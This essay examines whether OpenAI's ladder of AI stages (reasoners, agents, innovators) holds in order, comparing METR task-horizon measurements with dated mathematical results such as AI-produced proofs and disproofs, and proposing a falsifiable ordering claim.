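When the best models had a horizon of about an hour, Epoch AI asked why they hadn't automated most hour-long work. Billions of people were still writing emails, most of which take much less than an hour. Epoch AI thought there were deeper reasons than any slowness to adopt AI, strong enough to explain why even many ten-minute tasks hadn't been automated.

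Two of the reasons are domain and reliability. By some measures, only about 35% of tasks in the US economy can be done remotely, and fewer involve software. Many jobs also require success rates of 95% or more.

These two reasons can be expressed as different thresholds, each with its own date. At 50% reliability, the dates for a 24-hour horizon look like this:

| Kind of work | 24-hour horizon | Basis |
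|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks with checkable answers | By November 2026 | Measured |
| OpenAI researchers' requests, no intervention | Around March 2028 | Five-month doubling time from October 2026 |
| Computer use | May to November 2028 | Still 20 to 50 times behind software, doubling every 4.3 months |
| Designing evaluations for METR | No date | No horizon to extrapolate |

The dates in the middle two rows are rough, but a difference of 18 months or more between kinds of work is hard to reconcile with a stage that AI reaches all at once. The claim that "agents arrived in 2026" may hold for checkable software tasks but not for most of an office assistant's work.

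Epoch AI's remaining reason is that real tasks come bundled with other tasks and require knowledge that the AI doesn't have. To answer an email about a possible job, it would need to know whether the recipient wants the job and when they are free. To follow up on a conversation, it would need to know what the two people discussed. The length of a model's horizon doesn't capture this problem, because even a model with a horizon of a year would lack this information if nobody had given it access.

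Splitting the work into shorter tasks doesn't solve the problem. Even if an AI could do every one-second task, and so in principle do everything one second at a time, each task would depend on what had happened in the others. Fully automating email, for example, might require recording people's conversations throughout the day, which would raise privacy problems. How soon an agent can handle someone's email therefore depends partly on what that person and everyone they talk to will let it see.

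## Testing the order of the stages

OpenAI's ladder places reasoners before agents and agents before innovators. Knowing when AI reached any one stage isn't enough to test this order. On the threshold model, how much we can learn about AI from the order depends on whether the stages are cut-offs on the same scale.

### Stages on a single scale

Suppose each stage is defined by a minimum task horizon, with ten minutes for reasoners, 24 hours for agents and a month for innovators. A model with a one-month horizon also meets the 24-hour minimum, so every innovator is also an agent. This holds however fast or unevenly the horizon grows. Even if a single new model raised the horizon from five minutes to a year, it would reach all three stages at once.

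The ordering claim is then true by definition, just as a growing child must reach one metre before 1.2 metres, so we learn nothing about AI from it. The performance grades in Google DeepMind's ladder are also ordered by definition, because a system that outperforms 99% of skilled adults also outperforms half of them. This is harmless as long as nobody treats the order of the grades as an empirical finding.

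The gaps between stages are still informative, because a forecaster could be badly wrong about their length. For example, going from 24 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 2.8 doublings, or ten months at 3.6 months per doubling.

The order of the stages is also not guaranteed if they are defined at different reliability levels. Models have had 50% horizons of over four hours since November 2025, but the first model with an 80% horizon of one hour came out in February 2026. If "reasoner" meant one hour at 80% and "agent" meant four hours at 50%, agents came three months before reasoners.

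### Stages on different scales

OpenAI's stages don't share a scale. Axios likened them to the schemes carmakers use for self-driving, but those schemes grade only how much of the driving is left to a person. OpenAI's definitions switch from conversation to problem-solving, then to taking actions, then to invention. Axios also thought "reasoning" could be as hard to define as AGI.

An early critic of the ladder argued that its stages are separate applications or pathways, and that calling them levels was confused. Plenty of people act competently for an employer without being able to solve problems like someone with a doctorate, and organisations with no PhDs on staff run grocery stores and taxi companies. The critic couldn't tell whether AI would innovate before or after it could work independently for days, and suspected that the levels were mainly marketing, meant to make AI progress look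 predictable.

These examples prove that the order isn't logically necessary. They are weaker evidence about the order AI will follow, because different things are hard for AI and for people. To determine AI's order, we have to compare the dates when it reaches each stage.

If the stages have separate scales, "reasoners before agents" means only that one crossing date precedes another. Suppose the two dates are $g$ months apart and the task horizon doubles every $D$ months. Changing the agent threshold by a factor of

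$$2^{g/D}$$

is then enough to swap them.

The natural date for the reasoning stage is September 2024, when OpenAI released the first version of o1. According to Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024), Sam Altman said that month that o1 was taking the company from the first stage to the beginning of the second. Maginative's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path* adds that he called o1 the "GPT-2 stage" of a new kind of AI. GPT-2 was a primitive ancestor of the model behind ChatGPT, so someone with a stricter standard for human-level problem-solving might date the stage to o3, which came out in April 2025.

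Agents with a one-hour horizon at 50% reliability arrived in February 2025, five months after o1. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, horizons grow by a factor of $2^{5/4.3} \approx 2.2$ in five months, so lowering the agent threshold to about 27 minutes should have been enough to put agents first. In METR's data, the order reverses at a threshold somewhere between 11 minutes, which a model reached in June 2024, and one hour. The order also reverses if reasoners are dated from o3 instead of o1, because o3 came two months after one-hour agents.

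### Candidates for the innovator stage

Reports differ on what an AI must be able to do to reach the fourth stage. In the company document printed by Axios, it need only be able to "aid in invention", while Maginative describes innovators, the AIs at this stage, as capable of new scientific discoveries. The clearest candidates for this stage come from mathematics.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction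 that two others relied on. Withdrawing three of the 722 manuscripts hardly affects the case that the model is an innovator. Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) reports that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The hypothesis puts a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from a standard estimate, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says he started the search on an easier version of the setting, then steered it towards a setting where he might combine two ideas. He says Claude came up with a crucial step near the end.

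The Riemann proof is the greater achievement, but the manuscripts are better evidence that AI can innovate by itself, because most of them began with one prompt and no human guidance. The proof fits the weaker wording, since Claude aided in an invention.

A reader could also apply a stricter test and require an innovation that people can learn from. Alpöge released his proof as some 17 million lines of Lean code without a readable paper. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the written version is 60,000 pages long and that Alpöge suspects most of it is unnecessary. An AI proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, would pass the stricter test, because Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through it. That article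 appeared on 19 October, so requiring a proof that experts can follow barely changes the date.

There are earlier candidates, and they matter much more for the order:

- In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that this was only the second time anyone had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.
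- In May 2026, OpenAI announced that another unreleased model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the disproof has already inspired further work.
- By late May 2025, mathematicians had tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it slightly improved the best known solution on 23 of them and matched it on another 36.

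AlphaEvolve's results were modest. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, said an expert might have reached any one of them after a few months of work. But a research assistant who improved a third of the best solutions known would be aiding in invention.

### Which orderings survive

The table compares agent thresholds with o1 and with four of the innovator candidates. The crossing dates are those from METR's measurements.

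| Agent threshold | After o1 (September 2024)? | Before AlphaEvolve's results (May 2025)? | Before the Erdős disproof (May 2026)? | Before the 722 manuscripts (October 2026)? | Before the Riemann proof (November 2026)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes at 50% (June 2024) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10 minutes at 80%, or 1 hour at 50% (February 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 hour at 80%, or 8 hours at 50% (February 2026) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
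| 24 hours at 50% (by November 2026) | Yes | No | Unclear | Unclear | Just |
| 8 or 24 hours at 80% (not yet measured) | Yes | No | No | Probably not | Probably not |

OpenAI's order holds only if the o1 column and the column for the innovator candidate one accepts both have a "yes". If the innovator stage began in October 2026, the order holds for one-hour and eight-hour agents at 50% reliability. If it began with AlphaEvolve, the order fails for the eight-hour agents, which arrived nine months later.

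The 24-hour row matters most because 24 hours is the lowest sensible reading of "several days", but it is also the least certain. Kinniment and colleagues published their 27-hour measurement on 20 November 2026, the day Alpöge announced his proof. A public model with that horizon must already have existed, but it could have come out before or after the manuscripts of 6 October. If the newer tasks overstate the horizon by a factor of two, agents didn't reach 24 hours until after the proof. If "several days" means 72 hours, the best models are still 1.4 doublings short and would get there in about April 2027, so innovators came before agents.

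The comparison is also slightly biased against agents. The threshold model dates an agent by its public release, but several of the mathematical results came from models that OpenAI hadn't released. METR may not have measured those models, which could have had 24-hour horizons months before any public one. Dating both stages by companies' internal models would reduce this bias, but outsiders don't have the data.

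The order of two stages holds under every reasonable choice only if the latest date for the earlier stage comes before the earliest date for the later one. The dates for reasoners run from September 2024 to April 2025, those for innovators from May 2025 to November 2026, and those for agents from June 2024 to some time after November 2026. The range for agents overlaps both of the others, so neither "reasoners before agents" nor "agents before innovators" holds under every choice.

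The order "reasoners before innovators" holds by about a month if we count only results of at least AlphaEvolve's standard. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, an earlier system built around a language model, had found new mathematical constructions by December 2023, nine months before o1.

Choosing a threshold for agents helps show either that they came after reasoners or that they came before innovators, but not both. If agents need at least an eight-hour horizon, they came after reasoners on any of these dates. If a one-hour horizon at 50% success is enough, they came before innovators on any of these dates except FunSearch's. For the whole order to hold on every date except FunSearch's, agents would have had to arrive in the few weeks between o3 and AlphaEvolve's results. A two-hour threshold doesn't meet this condition, because the first model to reach it on METR's January 2026 tasks was o3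 itself. If o3 is also counted as the first reasoner, reasoners and agents arrived on the same day.

### Different orders in different domains

All this assumes that AI reaches each stage on a single date. METR expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A thousandfold range would be ten doublings, or three years at 3.6 months each. The Riemann proof came only 26 months after o1, so one stage could take longer to spread across domains than AI took to get from the second stage to the fourth.

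The order can also differ between domains. In mathematics, the first good example of agents doing weeks of work is the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026. If that marks the agent stage, innovators came first, since the Erdős disproof is three months older and AlphaEvolve's results are 15 months older. In AI research, agents came first. By November 2026 they could do day-long software tasks with checkable answers, but METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

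The mathematical half of this comparison is shakier, because the Fermat run is a single success and not a horizon at a stated reliability. An unsolved problem also has no human task time, since nobody has solved it. Gómez-Serrano's guess of a few months is about the best estimate available, and taken literally it would give AlphaEvolve a remarkably long horizon. AlphaEvolve matched or beat the best known result on 59 of the 67 problems, at a time when the best models had a horizon of about two hours on METR's software tasks. But it did so by generating and scoring large numbers of candidate programs, which is easy to do in parallel, while METR's horizon measures serial labour.

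How easily results can be checked explains the different orders better than the ladder does. Reinforcement learning suits work that can be checked. Newsroom America explains that it is hard to apply when nobody can quickly tell whether an attempt succeeded, as in choosing a new research direction. A proof is an innovation that can be checked, but no program can easily score the agency needed to handle someone's inbox for a week. If so, AI should prove new theorems before it can run an office, although the ladder lists agents first. That is what has happened so far, if computer-use horizons only reach 24 hours in 2028.

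Innovation may turn out to be two separate stages, first answering known questions and then, years later, finding questions worth asking. The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve chose its problems, and OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems it gave its model, so neither system had to find its own questions.

### What a rough order is good for

The ladder's defenders could reply that it was never meant as a law about when AI reaches each stage. It may instead describe products. OpenAI's main products did appear in the listed order: ChatGPT in 2022, o1 in September 2024, and Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, in January 2025. But a company largely controls the order of its releases. On this reading, the ladder is a decent guide to OpenAI's plans, and its success is weak evidence about which abilities AI must acquire first.

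OpenAI doesn't seem to use it consistently for that purpose either. Altman once explained that the company adopted the levels because the term AGI had become overloaded. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) doesn't report him placing the model on the ladder.

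A stronger defence of the ladder is that it helps with planning. A ministry or company preparing for AI doesn't need dates to the month, and the ladder gave it a fair idea of what was coming. Altman's June 2025 forecast that AI would produce novel insights in 2026 has held up well. Someone who acted on it would have had about a year to prepare for AI that solves open problems, and most published AI forecasts aren't nearly that useful.

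A coarse order of stages becomes risky when planners use it to justify waiting. A research funder that judged agents by office work in early 2026 would have seen that they were still bad at using a computer by sight. Because the ladder places innovators after agents, the funder could have concluded that innovators were some way off and postponed any decision about AI-written proofs. By October, it would have had 722 manuscripts to deal with. It would have done better to watch for each ability separately.

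### Are earlier stages prerequisites?

The strongest argument for a fixed order is that one stage makes the next possible. When Altman introduced o1, he said the most exciting thing about the second stage was that it "enables level three relatively quickly". An agent that can't work out what to do next won't make much progress on a task that lasts several days, so reasoning should have to come first.

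This argument is partly right, since Epoch AI found that progress was two to three times faster among reasoning models. Altman's prediction of quick progress also came true, since models' task horizons grew from under an hour to more than a day in about two years.

The faster trend among reasoning models shows that reasoning helps, but not that it is a prerequisite for agency. The second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which isn't a reasoning model, had a time horizon of 29 minutes in October 2024. If reasoning models double their horizon every 3.6 months and other models take two to three times as long, the others double theirs every 7.2 to 10.8 months. Getting from 29 minutes to 24 hours takes 5.6 doublings, so models without reasoning would have reached 24 hours between early 2028 and late 2029.

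By this estimate, whatever changed in 2024 brought 24-hour agents forward by 16 months to three years. That is a large effect, but it would mean that reasoning sped up their arrival and wasn't required for it. The estimate combines horizons from different task suites and assumes that the slower trend would have continued, which nobody can check. Models without reasoning might have stalled at a few hours. In that case Altman would be right that day-long agents needed reasoning, but still wrong that 29-minute agents did.

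It is also unclear whether reasoning itself lengthened horizons. Epoch AI notes that its division between reasoning models and other models isn't clean. Within the same few months, companies started spending more computing power on each answer, used more reinforcement learning in the later part of training, and had models write out their reasoning. Any of these changes could be responsible. Reinforcement learning is an especially plausible cause, because a company can reward a model for finishing a task with tools just as it can reward it for solving a maths problem. Reasoning and agency would then be two effects of one cause, and they would tend to arrive together whether or not the ladder has them in the right order.

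To separate these explanations, a researcher could train copies of one model with tools on the same tasks, let only some of them write out their reasoning, and give all of them the same computing power per task. If the copies without written reasoning stopped improving at some horizon while the others kept improving, reasoning would be a prerequisite for longer tasks. It would not be a prerequisite if both groups kept improving at different speeds.

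Later stages also influence earlier ones. Astra was the first OpenAI model trained with significant supervision from other models, and agents now do much of the work in OpenAI's research organisation. Agents are therefore helping to build better reasoners. This does not fit a ladder, in which each stage is finished once the next one starts.

There is even less support for the claim that an AI must be an agent before it can be an innovator. AlphaEvolve's search program keeps the work going, so the language model doesn't have to carry out a plan lasting several days. A model that turns one prompt into a finished proof does have to persist, but it doesn't have to act in the outside world for a user. The ladder's order may well be right for experimental sciences, because an AI chemist that had to order materials and run a laboratory for weeks would have to be an agent first.

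### An ordering claim that could fail

Evidence can refute a claim about the order of the stages only if someone fixes the claim's terms before the results come in. The claim needs a domain and, for each stage, a measure, a threshold and a reliability level. It also needs one rule for dating both stages, such as public release, and should include the observation that would prove it wrong.

A single pair of thresholds isn't enough, because the author could have picked a pair that happens to work. It is better to claim that the order holds across a whole range of thresholds. Here is an ordering claim about AI research that meets these conditions:

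> Public models will reach an 80% horizon of 8 to 72 hours on METR's software tasks before METR's staff judge at least 10 in a batch of 20 AI-designed evaluations to be useful.

This applies "agents before innovators" to one domain. Requiring half of a batch prevents one lucky design from deciding the result. The best public models probably have 80% horizons of roughly three to seven hours. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, models will reach the bottom of the range between December 2026 and May 2027, and the top between December 2027 and April 2028.

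If METR's staff get their batch of useful evaluations before models reach eight hours, the order is reversed at every threshold in the range. If they get it after models pass 72 hours, the order holds at every threshold. If they get it in between, whether the order holds depends on the threshold, and the claim is false as stated because it covered the whole range.

One domain can't establish an order for AI in general. Someone who believes the stages come in a fixed order should make the same kind of claim for several domains, including some where a program can't check the work, and say in advance how many failures would change their mind. Mathematics should count as one of those failures unless they can defend a threshold that puts the agent stage before the Erdős disproof.
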